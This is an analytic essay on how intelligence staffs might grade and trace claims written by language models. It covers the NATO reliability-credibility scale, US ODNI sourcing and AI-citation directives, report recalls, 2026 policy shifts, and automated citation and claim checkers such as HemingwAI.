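Original reports often carry a grade such as B2, in which the letter grades the source and the number grades the information. NATO armies and their close allies use this scale, often called the Admiralty code because the British Admiralty's naval intelligence division developed it during the Second World War. Its designers had agents, prisoners and patrols in mind, so it is not obvious what grade a sentence written by a language model should get.

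### The letters and the numbers

Source reliability is a grade for how far a source can be trusted, based on its record and access. Information credibility is a grade for how likely one item of information is to be true, whatever its source. The wording of the grades has changed a little over the years. The table takes its labels from *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) and summarizes the definitions from a 2003 NATO standard.

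| Grade | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some doubt in particular cases |
| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally, and good enough for some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Used before, and wrong more often than right |
| E | Unreliable | Has proved unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Has no record with the staff |
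| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Agrees with existing information from a different source |
| 2 | Probably true | Well supported by earlier reports, but perhaps not independent of them |
| 3 | Possibly true | Fits known behaviour, but lacks enough confirmation for a higher grade |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
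| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing is known that could be compared with it |

F means that a source has no record, and 6 means that there is no evidence either way about a claim. The lowest ratings are E, for a source with a bad record, and 5, for a claim that the evidence points against.

NATO wants analysts to grade the source and the information separately because reliable sources pass on bad information and unreliable ones sometimes tell the truth. If an agent with a perfect record reports something that contradicts every other report, the grade is A5, and the analyst would want to ask the agent where the story came from. If a satellite image confirms a known liar's story, the grade is E1, and the analyst can mostly forget about the liar and rely on the image.

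### How officers use the grades

In practice, officers tend to give matching grades. Samet summarises a study by Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) of reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried any grades. Of those that did, 87 per cent had one of the six matching pairs, A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6, and 74 per cent had the same pair, B2. When about three quarters of graded reports share a grade, readers can learn little from it about which ones to doubt.

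In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The officers differed from the school roughly one time in seven when grading the source and nearly half the time when grading the information. A flow chart that led them through the decision made no difference.

Samet then studied how 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course read the grades. They did the same exercises twice, two weeks apart. In one exercise, the computer had supposedly lost half of each grade, and the captains had to estimate the missing half. Ten followed the manual and treated the letter as no guide to the number. The other 27 thought a B report most probably had a 2, a C report a 3, and so on.

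An officer can reasonably derive the credibility number from the reliability letter when the staff knows nothing about a claim except who made it. The source's record is then the best available guide to whether the claim is true. But a reader who sees B2 may assume that somebody assessed the source and then checked the information against other evidence, when the officer assessed only the source.

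When the captains had to choose between a report with the better letter and one with the better number, they chose the one with the better number in 72 per cent of cases in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. They also estimated the probability that a report with a given grade was true. A drop of one step in the number lowered their estimate by about 15 percentage points, and a drop of one step in the letter lowered it by about 7. An error in the number therefore distorts the estimate about twice as much as an error in the letter, and the officers on the course often got the number wrong.

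The captains agreed closely on the order of the grades but not on what each one meant. Their estimates for both "possibly true" and "fairly reliable" ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. A commander who reads "possibly true" as 80 per cent may act on a report that its author thought was probably false. The exercises used no actual reports, and nearly half of the captains had never used the scale in a job, so working analysts might agree more closely.

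More recent results also suggest that how analysts interpret a grade depends on what they are asked. In one study, 74 Canadian and British analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but rated A5 information as more trustworthy.

Samet wanted to replace the two grades with one number, the probability that the report is true, and to keep the source's record separately for the people who manage collection. Irwin and Mandel, who reviewed the scale and similar methods more recently, argue that such methods mask analysts' subjective judgements more than they guide them, and prefer flexible guidelines suited to the case. Both criticisms are fair, but a single number would be a poor choice for text written by AI. A figure of 60 per cent would not show whether the doubt was about the deserter who told the story or the model that summarised it. An analyst can settle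 doubt about the model in a few minutes by opening the report, but usually cannot settle doubt about the deserter this way.

### One report counted twice

The scale's best credibility rating requires confirmation from another source, so analysts must know which sources are independent. Circular reporting, in which one claim returns by several routes, can make a single source look like several. A language model makes circular reporting easier because it can reword a report in seconds, and a reworded report is harder to recognize as a copy than a forwarded message is.

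Suppose the imaginary brigade staff thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the 9th Rifle Brigade has received bridging equipment. A deserter then says he saw bridge sections arrive. The staff judges that this report is four times as likely if the equipment has arrived as if it has not, so it multiplies the odds by 4. The odds are now 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

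A model summarises the deserter's report as "The 9th Rifle Brigade has received bridging equipment." A planner reads both the report and the summary, takes them for two independent sources and multiplies the odds by 4 again. The odds become 16 to 9, a probability of 64 per cent. The planner now thinks the equipment is probably there, although nobody has learned anything since the deserter spoke. If a neighbouring headquarters repeats the summary and the planner counts that too, the odds become 64 to 9, or 88 per cent.

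The right multiplier for a restatement is 1, because the model would have written the same sentence whether or not the deserter was telling the truth. The multiplier is harder to choose when a source is partly independent. A second deserter who heard the story from the first, but also saw some unusual lorries, might deserve a multiplier of 1.5. That would bring the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent.

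The grade can rise in the same way. If the deserter's report began as C3, a planner who mistakes the summary for confirmation may change it to C1. On average, Samet's captains put the chance that a report was true at 60 per cent for C3 and 87 per cent for C1.

Under the 2003 standard, an item should get no better than a 2 if its independence is in doubt. But an analyst can apply this rule only after noticing that the item may be connected to another report, and neither the letter nor the number shows which earlier report a claim came from. Writing the original report's reference number beside the grade would help. Readers of the report on the Chinese ship had a similar problem because a chatbot had merged the web material with the intercepts.

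*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) found that British national security officials were more willing to trust intelligence derived from AI when other, interpretable sources corroborated it. That is sensible as long as the model has not read those sources. If it has, their agreement with its summary shows only that it summarised them correctly. Checking the claim with a second chatbot is not much better. *A Spy's Guide to Running AI* (O'Neil, Lawler and Mears) cites research showing that different models' answers tend to converge, so two of them may well make the same mistake.

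The calculation is different for a reader who has only the model's summary and cannot tell whether it is based on a real report. Suppose that a report like the deserter's turns up 4 per cent of the time if the equipment has arrived and 1 per cent of the time if it has not, and that the model invents such a report in 5 per cent of the cases where none exists. The reader would then see the claim about 8.8 per cent of the time if the equipment has arrived and 6 per cent of the time if it has not. The multiplier falls from 4 to about 1.5, and the probability that the equipment has arrived rises only from 10 to 14 per cent.

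These rates are hypothetical, but the effect is general. An invention rate that sounds low can remove most of a claim's value when genuine reports of that kind are rarer still. Rare reports are often the ones a commander most wants.

### Four possible grades for a claim written by AI

Few official bodies or scholars have published proposals on this question. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned a study by Hughes and colleagues, who recommend that the government's head of intelligence assessment write guidance on uncertainty in AI-derived intelligence, including standard terms for caveats. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* calls it an open research question how to verify that a model's summaries can be traced to their sources.

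OSINT Combine's *A Framework for Evaluation of AI Outputs* guides open-source analysts in assessing a model's output for reliability, validity and consistency. Consistency is the weakest of these tests because a model can repeat the same wrong answer, as Gemini did with the monument in Innsbruck.

A staff that wants to keep the NATO scale could grade the model as a source, mark all its claims F6, give each claim the grade of the document it cites, or withhold a grade until a person has traced the claim to its source.

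The case for grading the model is that a staff already knows how to handle sources that are useful but sometimes wrong. O'Neil and colleagues, three former US national security officers, want organisations to manage a model much as a case officer manages a spy. Organisations would choose a model by its record on the task, save every prompt, note which parts of an answer somebody has corroborated, and check later whether the answer proved correct. When the supplier updates the model, they would treat it as a new source and test it again. The heads of GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Committee similarly write in their foreword to Hughes and colleagues' report that questions of source validation apply to AI systems as much as to traditional sources. A staff can also measure a model's record more easily than a spy's, by giving the model several hundred questions with known answers.

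Grading a language model with one letter is difficult because the letter would have to cover very different tasks. GPT-5.1, for example, was better at calculating distances than at converting coordinates to a metric grid. A staff could keep a separate letter for each task, as Samet suggested for human sources who report on several subjects.

A more serious objection is that the model summarising the deserter's report has no access to the bridge. If the model's B replaces the deserter's C, the reader loses the more important grade. The comparison with a spy is good advice on how to work with a model, but a poor reason to print a reliability grade beside its text.

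Marking everything F6 avoids claiming knowledge the staff doesn't have. It is also easy to automate, and it suits an answer that a new model gives from memory, without a source document. But when the model cites a real report, the staff has a basis for judging the claim, and marking the claim F6 discards that basis. Samet complained that F and 6 already gave analysts "an easy way out" of difficult evaluations. Readers will also stop noticing the grade if every sentence in a summary carries it.

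Readers may not treat F6 as neutral. The captains in Samet's study thought that a report whose source was rated F was about twice as likely to have its information rated 4 or 5 as 1 or 2. If officers still think this way, grading every AI-written claim F6 would make them too suspicious of accurate summaries at first. Once they got used to the grade, they might not be suspicious enough of inaccurate ones.

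A claim written by a model can be given the grade of the document it cites. This is right when the model has copied a sentence accurately, just as a report keeps its grade when a clerk retypes it. It also lets readers see that the deserter was graded C. The method fails whenever the document does not support the claim. The sentence about Colonel Rell in the brigade's summary cited a real intercept that never named him, so it would have inherited a grade that had nothing to do with him.

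A claim that a model takes from a graded report can keep the report's letter more safely than its number. The letter rates the source, so it stays the same whichever sentence the model uses, while the number rates a single item of information. A prisoner's report might contain a confirmed statement about his own battalion and an improbable one about a general's plans, and if a model merges the two, neither number fits the result. A claim drawn from several reports has no single letter to keep. Giving it the worst one is cautious, but would mark down a well-supported claim merely because the model also cited a poor source.

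Withholding the grade until a person has traced the claim deals with most of these problems. The person opens the cited report to check that it exists and supports the sentence, then copies the letter and judges the number afresh. At three minutes a claim, tracing a summary with 40 claims takes two hours, and a forward brigade produces a summary about every 12 hours. A tired analyst may also start approving claims without opening the reports. If reports today are anything like those in the field exercise, where most had no grade, a missing grade will not alarm anybody, so the draft would need a visible mark such as "untraced".

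Tracing seems the best rule for any claim that an order or an attack depends on, because such a claim is worth three minutes of checking. For the rest of a summary, a staff could let exact quotations keep both grades, since a program can confirm that the words match, and mark paraphrases as untraced. Much of an ordinary summary would then have no grade, but that is better than giving it a B2 that nobody has checked.

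### An invented prisoner, a fuel order and a web page

Three claims show how much an inherited grade can differ from a traced one. Two come from the imaginary summary of 12 March. The first cites a prisoner's interrogation that never happened. The second is that an attack would come on 14 March, which the model inferred from a real call in which a supply officer ordered fuel. Suppose the signals cell had graded that call A2. The third claim is that bridge sections have reached Kessen. The model took it accurately from a local news site that the staff grades C3, but a program had written the page.

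| Claim | Inherited grade | Grade after tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The prisoner's artillery has two days' ammunition | None, unless the model makes one up | None, and the claim comes out |
| The brigade will attack on 14 March | A2 | A2 for the fuel order, none for the attack |
| Bridge sections have reached Kessen | C3 | F3, unless the page's own source turns up |

A language model that invents a prisoner's interrogation report can also invent a grade for it, so analysts can't rely on a missing grade to expose the claim. B2 would be a likely grade, because it is probably common in any reports the model has processed, and it is high enough to reassure a reader without attracting attention. Software should therefore take grades from the database of original reports and never from the model's text. If an analyst can't find a report that may be in a restricted system, the claim should stay marked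 as untraced until somebody with access has looked.

The inferred attack is more dangerous, because under inheritance it gets one of the best grades on the scale. The A2 is correct for what the supply officer said, but the scale is for information that a source has provided, and the supply officer provided nothing about an attack. The attack is a conclusion, and an analyst should express it as a probability and give the reasons for it. A reviewer has to split the sentence in two and keep the grade only on the fuel order. The officials interviewed by Hughes and colleagues made a similar distinction, as they generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to work out causes.

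Tracing the claim to the web page can still produce the wrong grade. An analyst may open the page, find that it supports the model's sentence, and copy the C3. But the site earned its C when reporters wrote its articles. If a program now writes them, that record belongs to a different source, as it does after a supplier updates a model. The page may be based on a soldier's post, an enemy press release or nothing at all, and the letter should change to F until someone finds out. The number can stay at 3 if the claim fits what the staff knows about the brigade, because the staff can still judge information from an unknown source.

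The staff's own model repeated the page faithfully, so if the claim is false, either another model hallucinated it or somebody planted it. A US counter-intelligence official, quoted in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, said that AI has made deception "scalable" and that every source will become more suspect. This is a fair warning about open sources, where one program can fill twenty sites with the same story in different words, but it is probably too gloomy about a staff's own imagery and intercepts, which outsiders cannot produce in bulk as easily as web pages.

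An analyst who finds the claim about the bridge sections on five more websites should look for evidence that copying would not produce, such as a new photograph or a witness who can be contacted. Without such evidence, the analyst should count the six pages as one report.

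## US rules on sourcing and on citing AI

Citations let an analyst trace a claim to the report it came from, and US intelligence agencies had rules on them long before chatbots existed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issues these rules as numbered directives. Directive 203 sets standards for analysis, and Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources. Standard 206-01, a supplement issued in December 2024, contains the first requirements for citing AI.

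### Sources and uncertainty in a finished report

Congress ordered standards for intelligence analysis in 2004, partly because of a badly flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons programs two years earlier. National Intelligence University lists that estimate among those that stated confidence levels without explaining them. Under the current Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including their age and any possible deception. They must also explain how uncertain their main judgements are, support those judgements with evidence, and keep information separate from assumptions and judgements. British joint doctrine similarly requires separating facts from judgements.

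The directive defines words for probability as percentage ranges. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80, and "very likely" 80 to 95. These definitions improve on the NATO scale's "possibly true", which officers read in very different ways. But a language model can write "likely" without anyone having estimated a probability, and the reader will still take it to mean 55 to 80 per cent.

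Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source or a judgement depends on one. The endnote gives the document's originator, title, date and classification, and an identifier for finding it. Analysts should cite the most original usable source. If a model summarises a deserter's report, the endnote should cite the report itself, which makes it easier to notice when two claims have the same origin.

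During a crisis or a small unit's operation, an agency may issue a report without full sourcing if it lacks time to include it. The agency must reissue the report with the sources as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. This exception is reasonable for a warning of an imminent attack, but somebody may act on the report long before the sources arrive.

### What an analyst records about AI

Standard 206-01 covers information from public and commercial sources. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. The earlier version didn't mention AI, while the new one treats an AI tool as a source whose limits the reader needs to know, as Pangea Research explains. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists what analysts must record about the tool:

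- its name
- the model version and relevant settings
- the origin of its training data
- measures of its performance

The standard's example for generative AI also includes the prompt. Mason reproduces the example in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*. In it, an analyst asks an imaginary chatbot for a formal report on Beijing and adds, "Include citations from National Geographic." This is a poor example because a model that can't search the magazine may well invent the citations.

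Recording the prompt is still a good idea. An endnote quoting the intelligence chief's request to "summarise the evidence that the 9th Rifle Brigade will attack eastwards" would show a reader why the paragraph contained no evidence against an attack.

The other details are harder to supply. Companies often publish little about their training data. A performance figure is much less informative for a chatbot, whose accuracy varies widely between tasks, than for a program that looks for tanks in satellite images, where someone can count how many it found. An agent might write thirty search queries after a single instruction, so the analyst's prompt would reveal little about how it reached its answer. Federal News Network reports that the standard allows for new technologies that don't fit its categories.

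ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also requires an agency to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when its AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect their sources and methods. The people who use the AI remain responsible for the analysis.

Directive 206 also requires an agency that cites a short-lived source, such as a phone call or a chat transcript, to keep a record of it for at least a year. The drafters in 2015 presumably had conversations between people in mind, but a conversation with a chatbot fits the description. If the rule applied to the analyst's chat about the Chinese ship, the record should survive until at least spring 2027, but the rule applies only if the analyst cited the chat.

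### Which products and agencies the rules cover

All these rules apply to the intelligence community, which includes the CIA, the National Security Agency and the intelligence arms of the military services. The rules differ in the products and tools they cover.

| Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Directive 203 | All analytic products, with allowance for their purpose and the time available |
| Directive 206 | Types of product on a central list, when they go outside the agency that wrote them |
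| Standard 206-01 | All-source and open-source products that use public or commercial information |
| Directive 505 | AI that agencies develop, buy or use, with some exceptions |

Each agency nominates its own products for the list in Directive 206. A national assessment of China's navy is an obvious candidate, but a brigade's twice-daily summary may not be on the list. The rules also concern intelligence products, so they do not require an operations officer who copies a claim into a course of action to copy the endnote.

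Most of Directive 505, including the duty to tell recipients that AI was used, does not apply to free public chatbots that an agency has not modified and that its staff use lawfully on the same terms as the public. This exempts the tools an agency controls least, though the exemption is understandable because an agency can hardly audit a public website. Standard 206-01 would still require a citation if the chatbot's answer went into a product the standard covers.

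Standard 206-01 may not apply to a classified chatbot that reads only secret intercepts, because the standard covers public and commercial information. Directive 505 does apply.

If the report in the ship incident was of a type on the central list, the analyst probably should have cited the chatbot, because it combined open-source information with intercepts. Neither the type of report nor the tool has been publicly identified, so it is impossible to tell which of these rules, if any, the analyst broke.

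### Three faulty reports

The imaginary summary of 12 March cites interrogation report 31 for the prisoner's claim about ammunition, but no such report exists. Readers would immediately notice an endnote with no date or number, but a model can fill in every field, so the breach is discovered only when someone searches for the document. Directive 206 lets analysts omit details from an endnote to keep its classification low, as long as enough remains to find the source on a suitably authorised system. Someone with access to that system should therefore be able to determine whether the report exists.

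The claim that Colonel Rell commands the brigade cites a real intercept that doesn't name him. Its endnote can still be correct in every detail. Directive 206 says a source's relevance should be clear to anyone who opens it, so a reader has to open the intercept to discover the breach. The prediction of an attack on 14 March is a little easier to challenge, because "it will attack" expresses a judgement without any of the approved terms for likelihood. A careful reader can object to that without opening the source. If the model had written "it will probably attack", the inference would be just as weak, but the reader wouldn't have that clue.

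If an analyst writes a sound report and uses AI only to put it into the standard format, the chatbot is not a source for any of the claims, so Directive 206 does not seem to require an endnote for it. Whether it has "substantially influenced" the report under Directive 505 is a matter of judgement. Failing to mention the chatbot does little harm if the meaning is unchanged. But if the chatbot has changed a "could" to an "is", the report breaks Directive 203, and readers can't see this because they don't have the analyst's draft.

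| Fault | What the reader sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A complete endnote | A search for the document |
| Real source that does not support the claim | A complete and correct endnote | Reading the document |
| Meaning changed in reformatting | A confident sentence in the usual format | Comparison with the analyst's draft |
| AI supplied the conclusion, but the analyst did not cite it | No mention of AI | The analyst or the chatbot's log |

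The last fault was probably the most important in the ship incident. A report that conceals the use of AI looks the same as one written without it, so the citation rule depends on analysts knowing about it and being honest. The rule is still worth having because it gives an honest analyst a place to disclose the use of a chatbot and gives a supervisor a reason to ask about it.

### Revising or recalling a report

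*Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020), a memorandum from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out how agencies correct reports they have already sent. A "substantive revision" changes the content of a report that remains valid overall. A "substantive recall" withdraws a report because of serious doubts about its information, its source or its judgements. Removing the invented prisoner from the brigade's summary would probably take a revision, while the report on the ship's cargo would need a recall.

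The notice must go to everyone who received the original. It must state the reason, what recipients should do, and whom they can contact. Agencies may no longer use older labels such as "fabrication notice" in the subject line, so recipients must read the notice itself to learn that a source was invented.

Each agency then has to find any of its own products that repeat or rely on the faulty report, and promptly warn the people who received them. This makes a recall much slower than the original circulation. Suppose the brigade sends its summary to 20 staffs in one message, and five of them use the claim about the attack in two products each. Correcting the summary takes one notice from the brigade, a search by all 20 staffs, and ten more notices, because every affected product needs its own. If other staffs have used those ten products, they have to search their own work and send notices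 too.

None of this can start until somebody discovers the error, and by then the brigade may have published several more summaries. A search for the signals report's number also won't find a sentence such as "attack expected 14 March" if the planner left the number out. An officer who heard the claim in a briefing may never receive a notice.

ODNI's *Revision Recall* describes a machine-readable format for the notices, and the memorandum asks agencies to link them electronically to the original reports where possible. A retrieval tool could use those links to stop fetching recalled reports. Without a connection like this, the tool will keep giving a recalled report to the model, which may cite it in new drafts.

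### Faster adoption in 2026

The requirements for citing and disclosing AI date from the last weeks of the Biden administration. Under President Trump, the government has focused on adopting AI faster. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued three memoranda on 9 January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes their combined agenda as one of "wartime speed". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the department's AI strategy created a board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, said the department would treat barriers in "test and evaluation", among others,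 as "operational risks".

The board presumably cannot waive Directives 203 and 206, which the Director of National Intelligence issues, but it could waive the Pentagon's own requirements for testing a tool before analysts receive it. If it did, analysts would have no good figure for the tool's performance to put in their citations.

On 5 June 2026 Trump revoked National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's October 2024 policy on AI in national security. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and for dependence on single vendors. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the old policy also imposed "ideological mandates".

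Even someone worried only about hallucinations has some reason to favor adopting new models quickly, since newer models tend to make fewer errors. But not every upgrade is an improvement, so an agency that adopts each new model quickly also needs to test it quickly.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects that the new memorandum removes safeguards without replacing them. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework issued with Memorandum 25 banned some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC is mainly concerned with privacy and civil liberties, but such practices could also help catch unreliable tools. The senators who wrote about the ship made a similar complaint.

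Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets the memorandum and an executive order of the same week as a turn towards caution. The memorandum's text partly supports both readings. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", but also requires rigorous testing and keeps commanders accountable. It does not mention hallucinations or source citation.

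Revoking Memorandum 25 did not directly change the citation rules, but it left a gap in Directive 505, which directs agencies to manage risk using the practices in that memorandum. The duty to inform recipients about AI does not depend on the memorandum. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes all the directives discussed here and Standard 206-01, with a notice that the policies are under review.

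Trump's memorandum required a new policy on governing AI in national security systems by 3 September, and standard testing methods and a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations by 3 October. Some of the results may be secret, since the memorandum ordered a classified annex. Directive 203 already requires agencies to train analysts in its standards every year, so agencies could add practice in tracing AI-written claims without waiting for a new policy.

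## Automated checks of claims and citations

An analyst who spends three minutes on each claim needs four hours to trace the 80 claims in a draft to their sources. Software can do much of this work faster. Some programs check whether a cited document exists or contains a quotation, and others do the harder job of judging whether the document supports the claim. Other methods need no document and look for signs that the model was guessing.

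### Finding the document and the quotation

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program can check that an academic reference is real. The program extracts the title, authors, identifier, place of publication and year, looks for the work in databases and on the web, and compares each field with the record it finds. The title must match closely, but authors' names can be written in different ways. If the program finds no record, or any field is wrong, it labels the reference fake.

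GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 338 of 467 fake references that Shi and colleagues collected from real manuscripts. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five other tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty.

| Tool | Bad references caught, out of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
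| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The two tools that caught nearly all the fake references also flagged about half of the real ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute such errors partly to garbled text from PDF files and partly to database gaps. CheckIfExist (Abbonato, 2026) compares the wording of a reference with records in three scholarly databases, so a real work that none of them lists will look fake.

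A headquarters should be able to check citations more easily because its reports are numbered. Software can search for interrogation report 31 by number, and most false alarms would come from real reports in restricted systems that the search can't reach. The check takes almost no effort, so a staff might as well run it on every draft. It would have caught the invented prisoner in the brigade's summary of 12 March, but none of the other errors.

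In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, one report correctly described Synopsys's $35 billion acquisition of Ansys but cited a web page that had never existed. A lookup would catch that error. It would not catch the error in another report, which claimed that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024 and cited a real government page that gives the date as 3 November.

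A program can check a quotation by searching the document for the same run of words, ignoring differences in spacing and capitals. This is very reliable, though it fails when a model quotes its own translation of a foreign text. An exact quotation can also mislead. "The brigade will attack on Thursday" might come from a deserter who said, "My cousin says the brigade will attack on Thursday, but I doubt it." Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested whether snippets that two research systems had cut from web pages still made sense on their own. Between 4 and 6 per cent had lost important context.

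### Whether the source supports the claim

*FaithLens* (2025) defines a claim as supported by a source if an ordinary reader would agree that the claim is true according to that source. An entailment model makes this judgement automatically. It takes a passage and a claim, and returns a verdict such as supported, contradicted or neither.

Before an entailment model checks a draft against its sources, a program should split the draft into single claims. "The brigade has ordered fuel for a move on 14 March, so it will attack eastwards that day" contains a claim about fuel and a claim about an attack. If the source is an intercept about the fuel order, a test of the whole sentence may pass because so much of it matches. A separate test of "The 9th Rifle Brigade will attack eastwards on 14 March" should fail. The program has to replace "it" and "that day" with the brigade's name and the date,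 because the entailment model can't check the claim properly without them.

Checkers also need rules for awkward cases. *CompareDR* (2026), a test for AI-written research reports, has its judge model count a source as partial support if it backs only one part of a claim. Many sentences have no citation because an earlier sentence already gave one. *DEER* (2025), a similar test, links each of these sentences to the earlier one and uses the sources cited there.

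In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) test a checker that their company sells. They ran it on 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The checker uses two models from different providers to check each claim, adds a third unless the first two confidently find the claim supported, and counts a contradiction only when two models agree. It scored 79.5 per cent, level with the best system on the public leaderboard in November 2026. The score is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

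| Checker and test | Unsupported claims caught | Sound claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full checker, average of 11 datasets | 77% | 18% |
| One of its models alone, same datasets | 67% | 11% |
| Full checker, summaries of news articles only | 58% | 5% |

The news summaries are probably the closest to staff work. They condense a long article into several sentences and usually contain one wrong detail, such as two sides swapped or a wrong quantity. The checker missed 24 of the 57 unsupported claims in this set, although it beat every other system on the leaderboard.

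Simple rules can also produce errors. One rule in the checker compared the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 sound ones.

### HemingwAI

ASRC Federal, a US government contractor, has built a checker for military use that works with any language model and can run on an isolated network. *HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper, describes it.

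HemingwAI first rejects questions outside its subject. For the rest, it retrieves passages from a database of reference documents and has a language model write an answer. It then breaks the answer into triplets, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "9th Rifle Brigade, has headquarters at, Torvin". For each triplet, it searches the reference documents again and classifies them as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. A small language model also rates the answer for relevance, completeness and subjectivity. The answer shows supported claims in green and contradicted claims in yellow, and the user can click through to the page each verdict is based on.

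ASRC's military experts tried HemingwAI on Army doctrine, whose manuals each run to several hundred pages. During a live demonstration, the model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI flagged the mistake and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, Priority Intelligence Requirements. The experts suggested the page links because early versions named only the right manual, and the experts had to search it themselves.

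HemingwAI could verify 18 of the 22 claims in another answer, so it displayed a confidence score of 81.8 per cent. The score is the share of claims that passed, but its name could easily lead a commander to take it for the probability that the answer is right. It also gives every claim the same weight, so an answer with 21 correct details and the wrong town for a headquarters would score 95 per cent.

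For a more formal test, Adams and Banerjee used HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 questions and answers with reference passages and labels that show which answers contain hallucinations. They compared HemingwAI with a weak baseline, in which they asked Llama 3.2, a small open model, directly whether an answer contained a hallucination. In random runs of 100 examples, HemingwAI's accuracy was 11 to 21 per cent better. Chance alone can shift an accuracy figure by nine or ten points with so few examples, although HemingwAI was more accurate in every run. Adams and Banerjee don't mention giving Llama the reference passages when they describe the baseline. If Llama didn't have them, part of HemingwAI's advantage came from access to the passages.

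The trial on doctrine produced examples and favourable opinions from the company's own experts, but no count of the errors HemingwAI missed. Doctrine is much easier to check against than intelligence. An official manual gives one correct meaning for PIR, whereas a database of reports may place the same headquarters in Kessen on 3 March and in Torvin on 9 March. HemingwAI treats its reference documents as true, so its result for "headquarters at Kessen" would depend on which report it retrieved. A triplet also has no obvious place for a date or for words that express uncertainty, such as "may have".

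HemingwAI still seems sensibly designed. It shows the user which claim failed and where to look, which is much more useful than a warning at the top of the page.

### A draft with 80 claims

Suppose a draft has 80 claims, 4 of them unsupported, and a checker catches 75 per cent of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones. On average, it will catch 3 unsupported claims, miss 1, and wrongly flag 7.6 sound ones.

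| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 unsupported claims | 3 | 1 |
| 76 sound claims | About 8 | About 68 |

The analyst now has 11 claims to trace instead of 80, which takes about half an hour instead of four hours. Only 3 of the 11 are real errors, so the work will feel like a waste of time, and an analyst who has just cleared six false alarms may well accept the seventh flagged claim without tracing it. The error rate among the claims that passed is about 1.4 per cent, down from 5 per cent among all 80.

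That is a big improvement, but the draft probably still contains an error. If the misses are independent, a checker that catches 75 per cent of unsupported claims has about a 32 per cent chance of catching all four. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need to catch 97 per cent of unsupported claims.

At the average rates that Hobbs and Hinson report, the check would raise about 14 false alarms on the same draft and have a 36 per cent chance of catching all four errors. The example is therefore fairly realistic, though it slightly understates the number of false alarms.

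Primer, a company that sells AI to the military, advertises much better results for its product RAG-V, which adds a fact-checking step after retrieval. According to *For artificial intelligence to be mission-critical, it must hallucinate less*, a sponsored post in Breaking Defense, RAG-V cuts the error rate from 5–10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. To do that by catching errors, it would have to catch 98–99 per cent of them. This might be possible on easy questions, but the post gives no test data. A company would need about 3,000 answers without an error to be reasonably sure that the rate was no higher than 0.1 per cent. A buyer should ask to see those answers and find out how many correct answers RAG-V rejects.

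### Long reports and agents

Checking gets harder when a claim draws on several documents. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on sentences from long research reports. The checkers had to search the wider literature, because a cited paper can support a claim and still be outdated or disputed.

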